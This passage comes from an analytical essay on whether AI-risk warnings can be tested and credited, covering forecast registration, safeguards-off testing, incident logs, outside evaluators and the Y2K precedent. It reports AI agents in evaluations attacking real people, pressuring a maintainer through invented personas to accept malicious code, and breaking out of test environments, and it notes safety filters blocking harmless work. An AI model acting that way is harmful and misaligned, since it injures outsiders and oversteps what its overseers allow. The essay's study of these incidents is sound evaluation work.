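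Mueller expects AI alarmists to find another excuse. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, he jokes, they can claim to have been 90 percent right. That claim would be wrong, because survival fits a forecast of zero slightly better than a forecast of 10%. As the earlier figures showed, one decade of survival should lower such a forecaster's credibility only slightly, but the effect adds up over many forecasts. If twenty independent disasters each really had the 10% chance that forecasters gave them, there would be only a 12% chance that none occurred.

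*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the most forceful version of the objection. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop alien aims and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes predictions about superintelligent systems that don't exist, but no testable ones about the systems that do. When a chatbot behaves kindly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its makers trained it to seem kind. Barnett and colleagues point out that one could dismiss anybody's kindness as an act. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

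They also complain that the theory fits the facts badly, because people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The two complaints are in tension. If the theory implies that people should have caught such plots by now, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it implies that an AI wouldn't try until it could win, then good behaviour from today's weaker systems is only slight evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean the latter, since they argue that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone. That makes the theory very hard to check in time. It could still be true, but a theory this hard to check is a poor basis for the near-certainty in the book's title.

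Barnett and colleagues' own forecast is no easier to check. They expect AI to pass through intermediate levels of power at which engineers can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Someone who expects a sudden failure at the end could accept all those fixes without changing their mind. If both sides expect to see the same things until the last stage, the charge of being unfalsifiable applies to both.

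The objection is strongest against warnings such as "AI will cause a catastrophe unless we take safety seriously", which give no mechanism, date or specific action whose effects anyone could examine. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, defenders of such a warning can always find someone who took safety seriously and claim that this prevented one.

The defense that mitigation prevented the harm doesn't work for a conditional forecast when people can check who carried out the mitigation. Suppose an expert warns in January that, before the end of the year, criminals using a certain AI model will break into at least a tenth of the banks that haven't repaired a particular flaw by March. Only what happens to the banks that skip the repair can test this forecast. If nobody breaks into them, the warning was wrong, however hard the engineers at the other banks worked. If every bank makes the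 repair, an investigator can still test the model on a copy of the old software. That would show whether the model could have broken in, but not whether criminals would have tried.

Most real warnings fall somewhere between these two. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Both warnings include a timeframe, and Hubinger's also includes a probability. But Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. Someone who issues a warning without recommending any action can hardly take credit for prevention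 later.

Journalists can blur even the dates of forecasts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave a single forecast of a more than 10% chance by 2030, which seems to combine Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's probability. Sceptics who rely on it could declare a false alarm about six years before Hubinger's forecast period ends.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who sides with the AI safety community, wrote that it will be fair to say the community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't emerged within ten years at the most.

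### Who gains from the alarm

Some sceptics think that AI companies warn of danger because they profit from doing so. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including competitors that give their models away. He adds that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to interest investors. Warnings of catastrophe can make a technology sound powerful, and therefore valuable.

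In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball makes a broader complaint. He accepts that AI brings serious risks, from disinformation to lost jobs, but thinks the industry has used the extinction story to set the terms of debate, since boosters and doomers both proclaim how powerful the technology is. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) he adds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Some early forecasts support his point about predictions, such as those that expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades of 1956. But these forecasts were wrong about how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to doubt warnings that give dates but doesn't suggest that powerful AI would be safe.

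A speaker's motive for warning affects how far people should trust the warning, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if a danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. A listener who thought the danger 50% likely before the warning should raise that estimate only to 57%. If the company would warn only 10% of the time when there was no danger, the estimate should rise to 89%. The motive argument is therefore strongest where outsiders have only the company's word, as with the two unnamed safety tests behind the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The motive matters much less when there is published evidence that others can check.

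The view that the warnings are marketing also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who quit. They may still be wrong, but they are not helping their former employer sell anything. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and that Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma issued warnings as they resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sacks makes a different version of the argument. He blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he says wealthy philanthropists have funded with about $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). But ignoring everyone with an interest in the debate would exclude almost everyone in it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, claims that some people spend tremendous sums to convince the public that AI is nothing to fear, though Clark co-founded Anthropic and has his own interest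 in the matter. Sacks is an investor whose firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Barnett and colleagues open their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of leading to the end of the world.

### When a false alarm was worth raising

Even if a warning was a false alarm, the expert may have been right to give it. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, uses the example of wolves attacking a flock. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, then stopping one attack is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms.

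The arithmetic is simple. Let C be the cost of responding to an alarm and L the cost of an attack, and let e again be the share of the harm that the response removes. The villagers respond to one real alarm and n false ones, which costs them (n + 1) × C and saves them e × L. Responding to all of them is worthwhile as long as

(n + 1) × C ≤ e × L.

If L is 100 times C and the response always works, the villagers break even at n = 99. If the response works half the time, they break even at 49 false alarms, and if it works a tenth of the time, at nine.

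If the response always works, then a warning is worth giving whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. When a shepherd warns at just over 1%, no attack would have come nearly 99 times in 100. Every one of those warnings is still justified, because that depends on what the shepherd knew when giving it, not on whether the wolf would have attacked. In the fable the boy was lying, but Grace notes that people now accuse others of "crying wolf" merely for being openly alarmed about something that turned out fine.

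Sceptics can accept the formula and dispute the figures in it. According to another report in Fortune (2026), Sacks believes that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race, which would make C enormous. The chance of harm is just as uncertain. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Irish Times, contrasts nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5% with a larger group, including people with good forecasting records, who put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. She thinks the second group is probably closer, but that the wide spread shows how little anyone knows. Some of the gap arises because the two groups were answering different questions. Still, at Grace's threshold of 1%, only the higher figure would justify action. If the harm were a thousand times as large as C and the response were effective, both would.

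The formula gets less trustworthy as the stakes rise. If L is a billion times C, it justifies acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, which nobody can distinguish from a chance a thousand times smaller. Experts who warn of extinction should therefore give evidence about the probability, because the size of the loss alone would justify almost anything. Grace describes the related problem that someone who warns only of unlikely events could raise any number of alarms without ever being held accountable. She proposes scoring many predictions from the same person or movement together.

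In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a harm that the wolf arithmetic leaves out. Marcus is sceptical of today's AI but not of AI risk. He wants society to work much harder on safety, and thinks that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. He objects to people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was two or three years away, because he fears that when AGI does arrive, people will have heard the warning too often to listen. In the wolf example, the total loss from a false alarm would then be C plus whatever the village loses by staying in bed next time.

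Marcus also thinks the exaggeration has backfired. He argues that the doomers gave the companies free publicity by describing language models as nearly AGI, and helped convince the American government that it had to have the technology, even for war. If he is right, the warnings sped up the development that the doomers wanted to slow. This is plausible, but he infers it from the order of events, and investors and generals had other reasons to want capable software.

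He also calls the short timelines failures too early. He objected to them in the summer of 2025, and forecasts of two to three years from that date run out between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of his objections, written about a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, was that he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention.

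## The case that good records can show what was prevented

People who see the prevention paradox as mainly a failure of record-keeping and communication argue that evidence could count against a warning about AI if experts wrote down the right things in time and told the public about them. This is their reply to sceptics, who complain that nothing could count against such a warning.

A record of how hard people worked isn't enough, because it would look the same if the danger had been imaginary. A useful record has to help with the sum

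harm averted = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard,

in which only the last term is visible afterwards. Experts have five main ways to estimate the missing term.

### Forecasts registered before anyone acts

The easiest record to make is a conditional forecast that an expert publishes before people respond to the danger. *Save 2050* proposes a platform where each entry should state the period and place the forecast covers, the quantity it concerns, a probability or range, the conditions under which it holds, the evidence behind it, and who made it. Forecasters who change their minds would add a new version and leave the old one in place, so nobody could quietly replace a failed forecast. Neil Ferguson benefited from something similar in 2020, because his team's projection for an unchecked epidemic was already on record when sceptics claimed that he had retracted it.

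A forecast is much easier to check if it includes numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times the damage should be reviewed if the yearly figures don't change. A safeguard could also hold those figures down, so the entry needs one number for the damage expected with the safeguard and another for the damage expected without it.

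A deadline limits how long an expert can keep saying that the harm is still to come. But only people who ignore the warning test it, as in the earlier bank example. If everyone acts, nobody can check the most important part of the forecast, what would happen without action.

This gap gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example that is easily adapted to safeguards. Suppose one safeguard works half the time and another works a quarter of the time, and officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. They penalise the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the forecaster honestly reports 50% and 25%, the officials choose the better safeguard and the average penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better safeguard and 25% for the worse one, the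 officials choose the worse one, whose results are easier to predict, and the average penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the 20% was false, because nobody tried that safeguard. An alarmist could exploit the same gap by forecasting disaster for a course of action that nobody is going to take.

The gap closes if every option has some chance of being chosen. For example, a lottery might make one bank in ten wait a month for a software repair. Officials can then divide each bank's score by the chance that the bank was put in its group, so each unrepaired bank counts ten times. Boeken and colleagues prove that forecasters scored this way do best by being honest about both groups. However, few regulators would run such a lottery for a dangerous flaw.

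Some COVID-19 forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short way ahead, before any new measure could change the result. A record of these short forecasts shows whether a person can forecast at all, though even an accurate record doesn't confirm the same person's alarming long forecast.

### Tests with the safeguards off

AI developers can test the same system with and without its safeguards, whereas a government cannot rerun an epidemic without its public health measures. In a safeguards-off test, evaluators remove a model's protective filters and measure what it can do. They can then repeat the tasks with the filters on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, can run the safeguards-off test because developers trust it to disable the filters that block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the aim is to find a model's maximum capability,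 so testers also give the model the internet access that a skilled human attacker would have.

In an invented example, a model completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts without its filters and in 2% with them. The filters remove 95% of its successes, which gives a rough value for e, the share of the harm that a safeguard removes. The absolute rates also matter. If the filters cut the success rate from 1% to 0.05%, they would still remove 95% of successes, but they would prevent only about one success per 100 attempts instead of 38.

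The method's main attraction is that its results can count against the person who gave the warning. If skilled testers remove every filter and the model still can't do the task, the filters didn't prevent the harm. If the model succeeds, a sceptic can no longer say it was incapable of causing harm.

AISI examined the abilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model sometimes completed a simulated break-in to a company's network but failed against a simulated industrial control system. Neither simulation included people defending the network or a penalty for setting off alarms, so the successes don't show that GPT-5.5 could break into a well-defended company.

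Evaluators also need to know which safeguard produced a result. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) studied systems that answer biology questions, in which an added filter screens the answers of a model that already refuses some questions. It measured how much more often each system intervened on risky questions than on similar harmless ones. Two of six combinations of model and filter passed. In both, the underlying model, Claude Opus, produced a difference of 55.3 percentage points on its own. One filter added nothing to this difference and the other reduced it by 4.3 points, though anyone who looked only at the final refusals might have credited the filters.

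Both systems also interfered with a lot of legitimate work. On 104 fresh pairs of questions, they still distinguished risky questions from harmless ones, but Mahato could not confirm that they intervened on fewer than 20% of the harmless ones, the limit set in advance. A record of what a safeguard blocked should therefore include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would look perfect.

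Mahato does not claim that any of these filters reduced biological risk, because the study measured no real-world outcome. This is the chief weakness of safeguards-off tests, which show what a model can do but not whether anyone would have used it that way or could have done the same damage without it. Reassuring results also need caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, in a note added six days after publication, that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

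Switching off safeguards can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing with open internet access began to act against real people. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations protect outsiders but add another difference between the test and ordinary use.

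### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

If some organisations use a safeguard and others don't, investigators can count real incidents in both groups. The invented figures below are for an industry where half the firms install a filter against AI-assisted attacks.

| Group | Incidents per 100 firms before | Incidents per 100 firms after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 7 | −1 |

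The filter's manufacturer would like to claim that it averted five incidents per 100 firms. But incidents also fell by one among the firms that never installed it, perhaps because the police had arrested a gang, and the adopters would presumably have enjoyed that improvement anyway. The estimated effect is therefore

(3 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −4,

or four incidents averted per 100 firms, not five. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Without the filter, the adopters would have had an estimated seven incidents, so the filter prevented four out of seven, which makes e about 57%.

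The estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had installed the filter. Investigators can check whether the groups' incident counts rose and fell together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the filter. Firms that buy filters may also train their staff and replace old computers. If those steps alone would have taken the adopters from eight incidents to five, the filter averted only two.

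Attackers may also switch from the protected firms to the others. If this added one incident to the non-adopters' total, the underlying trend was a fall from eight to six, and the filter spared the adopters three incidents instead of four. Only two of those three were prevented overall, because the third moved to a non-adopter.

Small groups also make the estimate less reliable. If each group has 100 firms and incidents strike them independently, an apparent effect of four could easily arise by chance even if the filter did nothing. With 10,000 firms in each group, the true effect would probably lie between three and five.

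When the assumption about trends is reasonable and the groups are large, this is the best of the five methods for showing that a safeguard prevented harm. The non-adopters' seven incidents are evidence that the danger was real, and with thousands of adopters, their better record is unlikely to be luck. It is also the method people would most like to apply to Y2K, since some countries did far less repair work than others.

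The comparison needs a group without the safeguard, so it is impossible once a developer adds a filter to its model for all users at once. Developers could preserve a temporary comparison by introducing the filter in steps and choosing at random who gets it first, which would also make the groups more alike. Delaying a safeguard for some users is reasonable when the harm is spam or faulty code, but not when it is a pandemic. Comparing incidents also can't measure protection against something that has never happened to either group.

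### Models of a world without the safeguard

If there is no comparison group, researchers can try to calculate what would have happened without the safeguard, as atmospheric scientists did for the ozone treaty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out how to do this for AI misuse. Researchers break the risk into representative scenarios and estimate the harm people would do without AI separately from the harm AI adds. They then choose measurable signs of a model's ability, such as its scores on standard tests, and work out how these signs should change the estimates.

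In its simplest form, such a model multiplies

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A safeguards-off test helps estimate the chance of success. The other three quantities have to come from crime statistics, past incidents and expert opinion, and small errors in them multiply. If each of the four could be half or double the best guess, the final estimate could be up to sixteen times too high or too low. A safeguard estimated to have averted $10 million in damage might have averted as little as about $600,000 or as much as $160 million.

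*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models of cyberattacks. In seven of them, attackers using the best AI then available caused more expected harm than attackers without it. The method therefore doesn't always support a warning, since it can show that AI adds nothing in a particular scenario. But the paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions, because the science is young and its methods are limited. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. That gap is serious because a biological catastrophe is also a harm that nobody can study with a comparison group.

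Even a model that fits the facts may be wrong about what a safeguard prevented. Suppose investigators count ten successful attacks in a year when a filter was in use. One modeller assumes 1,000 attempted attacks and a filter that stopped 99% of them. Another assumes 20 attempts and a filter that stopped half. Both assumptions fit the ten successful attacks, but the filter prevented 990 attacks under the first and ten under the second. To choose between them, investigators would have to count the attempts or find a place where the filter worked less well.

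Researchers can at least find out who is good at answering such questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasters on events in a simulated world. The benchmark copies the world at a chosen moment, changes one thing in the copy and lets it run, which shows what the change would do. This can't be done in the real world, where only one history happens. Skill in the simulation may not transfer, however, since real people don't follow rules that a programmer wrote. *Save 2050* says a wrong simulator is far more dangerous than a single wrong prediction, and recommends scoring several competing simulators in the same way as human forecasters.

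### Logs of near misses and repairs

Near misses are more common than disasters, so organisations can count them even when no disaster has happened. In its account of its July 2026 incident, for example, AISI recorded both what nearly happened and what stopped it.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then used several invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

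This makes it hard to argue that AI agents would never do such a thing unprompted. The report also helps to distinguish safeguards from luck. A human reviewer caught the code, as intended, but AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. An accurate log would record those cases as partly luck. AISI also cautioned that its test settings had helped cause the behaviour, and that it couldn't say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

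A log needs to record how many times something could have gone wrong, as well as how many times it did. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 47,000, compared with about one in twelve at AISI, but the two rates measure different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, and had given its agents open access to the internet. Anthropic counted successful break-ins from test environments that it said were misconfigured. A log that gave only the totals would mislead people about both rates.

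The log should also record repairs and their dates. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed their design. It resumed most testing around the end of September. Investigators can now look for the same kind of incident before and after the repairs. If agents keep trying to attack outsiders and the new controls stop them, each blocked attempt is evidence that the repairs work. If no agent tries again, investigators can't tell from the log whether the repairs were necessary.

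A count of repaired software flaws also overstates how many attacks were prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws. This applies to the flaws that companies have repaired through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for finding them with Claude Mythos.

Logs also include only what somebody noticed. AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and it has since begun auditing older tests for behaviour it may have missed. A rising count of near misses may therefore mean that monitoring has improved.

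### Who keeps the records

The people who keep these records often have a stake in them. A developer looks better if its log contains few incidents, while an expert who has warned of disaster looks better if the log contains many. Both can mislead without falsifying anything. For example, a forecaster could register twenty forecasts in private and publish only the two that came true.

An independent custodian can stop a forecaster from writing twenty forecasts and revealing only the one that came true, by holding all twenty and recording when each arrived. If a forecast contains secrets, the forecaster can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. When the forecaster later reveals the text, anyone can check that it matches the code. The custodian still has to count the forecasts, because a hash proves that the text existed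 when the hash was published but doesn't show whether the forecaster hid nineteen others.

Outside evaluators can do the same for tests and incident logs if they have enough access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing the withheld information. This is a sensible compromise because readers can learn when a result has been withheld over METR's objection.

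Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and at its level of access it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. For now, the restriction applies in a field where independent evidence would be especially valuable, because models are least reliable there and comparison groups are impossible.

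Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that these arrangements are voluntary and that the companies still control much of what evaluators see. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm it already runs a joint business group with, to evaluate it from the inside. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because an evaluator who might lose a larger contract has a reason to accept the company's account of a year without incidents.

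Published safety cases would give evaluators specific claims to check. Before release, a developer could state what harm it believes its safeguards prevent, how large that harm would otherwise be, and what evidence supports each claim. Critics could then dispute a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the company is trustworthy. Evaluators could vouch for evidence too dangerous to publish, such as details of what a model did with its filters off.

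Mahato's study offers a good format for such records. It lists each piece of evidence beside the strongest claim it supports, and does not report a reduction in risk where nobody measured a real-world outcome. A developer could also state in advance what result would make it withdraw a claim. For instance, it could commit to no longer crediting its filters with preventing attacks if the unfiltered model proved no more helpful than a web search. The public might still not believe a favourable record, but sceptics would have a fair way to test it.

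Outside evaluators can keep adding to their records only while they have access to new models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) cites reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' latest models, and adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If this continues, AISI will have good records for older models but none for the models people are arguing about.

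## Did the Y2K repairs and the ozone treaty prevent the predicted harm?

Two warnings are now old enough for people to judge whether the response prevented the harm. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers would misread the year 2000 (Y2K), and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. In the 1970s and 1980s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out.

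There is very strong evidence that phasing out CFCs prevented serious harm, so people who now dismiss both the ozone and Y2K warnings as scares are wrong about ozone. Y2K is harder to judge. The repairs prevented many failures, but the worst predictions were badly wrong, and nobody collected the evidence that would show how much of the money was well spent.

### The date fault and its repair

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. This caused trouble when a program had to compare dates on either side of the year 2000. To find the age of a child born in 1995, a program running in 2000 should calculate

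2000 − 1995 = 5,

but with two-digit years it calculates

00 − 95 = −95.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives a similar example from Berlin's German Opera. Its payroll software took the year to be 1900, so it treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a subsidy for families with children.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led the international Y2K work of Deloitte & Touche's consulting group, so he knew the repairs well but also had a stake in their reputation. He describes several related faults. Some personal computers would have set their clocks back to 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. *Y2K* (ephektikoi, 2026), an essay by a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry, points out that many faulty programs would have kept running and produced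 wrong answers instead of crashing, and that such errors can go unnoticed for weeks.

Engineers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year, or they could use a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 19, for instance, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Finding the dates was the hard part. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar and local hotels for the consultants working on General Motors' European systems.

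The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Worldwide estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas admits they are not well supported. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes the $500 billion figure to a journalist at Newsweek.

### What failed in tests and after midnight

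Engineers could see the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. In 1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and turned its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the system that recorded working hours failed. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same kind of test in 1998, its reactor's computers didn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile system would have failed to respond to an attack. Nobody had yet repaired these machines, so the tests show that the fault was real.

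These are also the most dramatic results, and they don't show how often ordinary machines would have failed. Thomas gives a better guide, using figures from the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% of them (83) used dates, and 4% of those were faulty, which is about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. Kraft still had good reason to test them all, because nobody knew in advance which three were faulty. It would have to destroy food if a faulty controller left it unsure whether the food was properly cooked.

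The failures after the rollover were mostly small. The Senate committee found that organisations worldwide had reported hundreds of problems, quickly corrected most of them, and suffered no serious disruption. Medicare, the American health insurance programme, made $50 million in payments one day late, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. The committee compiled its list partly from news reports and couldn't verify every incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

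The most serious harm Thomas describes happened in Britain. From January 2000, a computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when it estimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the hospitals told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

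Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's finding that nothing caused serious disruption, or with the minor faults it described, all outside the safety systems, at seven nuclear plants. His figure needs better support before anyone uses it as evidence of what the repairs prevented.

Some of the repairs caused failures. According to Thomas, a botched repair stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours and left it with very little data for several days. The Senate committee reports that a telephone company's Y2K software update filled the government listings in Milwaukee's directory with errors. Any estimate of how much harm the repairs prevented has to subtract the harm from failures like these.

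Organisations also had little reason to report their mistakes. The committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chair, told the Senate that many people overseas were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Underreporting could hide many faulty invoices but not a national blackout, so it doesn't show that the severe predictions were right.

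### The countries that did little

The economist John Quiggin makes the best case that most of the repairs were unnecessary. He argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that if the repairs prevented a disaster, places that made few of them should have had one. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries had done almost nothing. None of these countries suffered significant failures, and neither did the many small businesses that had made no preparations.

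Some of this evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to publicise the problem, estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999 and 65% in 2000, or about twice as many. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argued that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. He concluded that organisations should have repaired only a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest after they failed.

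However, zero failures in one year don't justify a forecast of zero for the next. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, there was still about a 5% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been between five and six. The calm of 1999 was also partly due to the repairs, because most companies had aimed to finish them by December 1998. But even if Quiggin's estimate was somewhat too low, half a dozen critical failures would have been far less serious than the collapse people feared.

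Australia's Treasury had also been calmer than most. It was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

The Senate committee's own forecast also supports the sceptics. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a summary of the committee's first report in early 1999, reports that the committee expected only "a bump in the road" at home and the most serious effects abroad. The forecast for the United States was about right, but organisations there were busy with repairs, so its accuracy is little evidence of what would have happened without them. The forecast for less prepared countries came much closer to testing this, and it was wrong. The committee itself called the low level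 of disruption abroad somewhat surprising.

### Were the unprepared countries really unprepared?

Defenders of the repairs reply that countries such as Italy benefited from work that others had already paid for. When a software company corrects its product, customers everywhere can install the correction. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few cents, so late starters caught up quickly. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their own facilities abroad and pressed their host countries to prepare, and that many organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem at almost no cost.

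Quiggin has two answers to this. He says shared tools can't have mattered much if engineers really had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. This argument is stronger against the fears about chips inside machinery than against those about business software, which automated tools could scan. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy Italy. This is a good objection to the size of Australia's programme, because not every rich country had to pay to develop the tools, though someone did. But nobody deciding in 1996 could have counted on the tools becoming so good.

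Spending figures show that Italy also spent money on Y2K repairs, so it can't serve as an example of a country that made none. Thomas reproduces estimates of 1999 spending per telephone line, with lines as a rough substitute for computers. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38.

But the United States had been making repairs for years. If it spent $100 billion in total, it spent about $580 per line. If Italy spent very little before 1999, as its late start suggests, the Americans spent roughly six times as much for a similar result. These figures are crude, but they make it hard to attribute how few problems Italy had at the new year entirely to its own repairs.

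Another reply is that less prepared countries depended less on computers. That is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied on older programs. But ephektikoi claims that countries that computerised later bought newer systems with four-digit years. Neither provides a count of old programs by country, which would settle the matter. The Senate committee acknowledged that little was known about how far other countries had automated their power and telephone networks.

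The third reply is that people were ready to fix problems as they arose. Power companies and others put extra staff on duty overnight or switched to manual operation. This probably prevented some disruption, but it supports the sceptics more than the defenders, because keeping staff on standby costs much less than repairing every system. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Many businesses had therefore shown they could fix problems after they appeared.

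Events at two aluminium plants show how both sides can be right. On 31 December 1996, control software at one plant couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year, causing an expensive shutdown that damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time and avoided the damage by switching to manual control.

Waiting for a system to fail before repairing it is a bad policy when nobody will notice the failure, or when the first failure does irreversible harm. The Down's syndrome error caused no crash to alert the hospitals, and by the time someone noticed it, correcting the software couldn't help the women who had already received wrong results. An air-defence missile also has to work the first time. Systems like these were worth repairing in advance even if most office computers weren't.

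### How much of the spending was justified?

The date fault was real, but some people exaggerated its likely effects. The research firm Forrester predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Bennett as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession. A minority of people stored bottled water and canned food.

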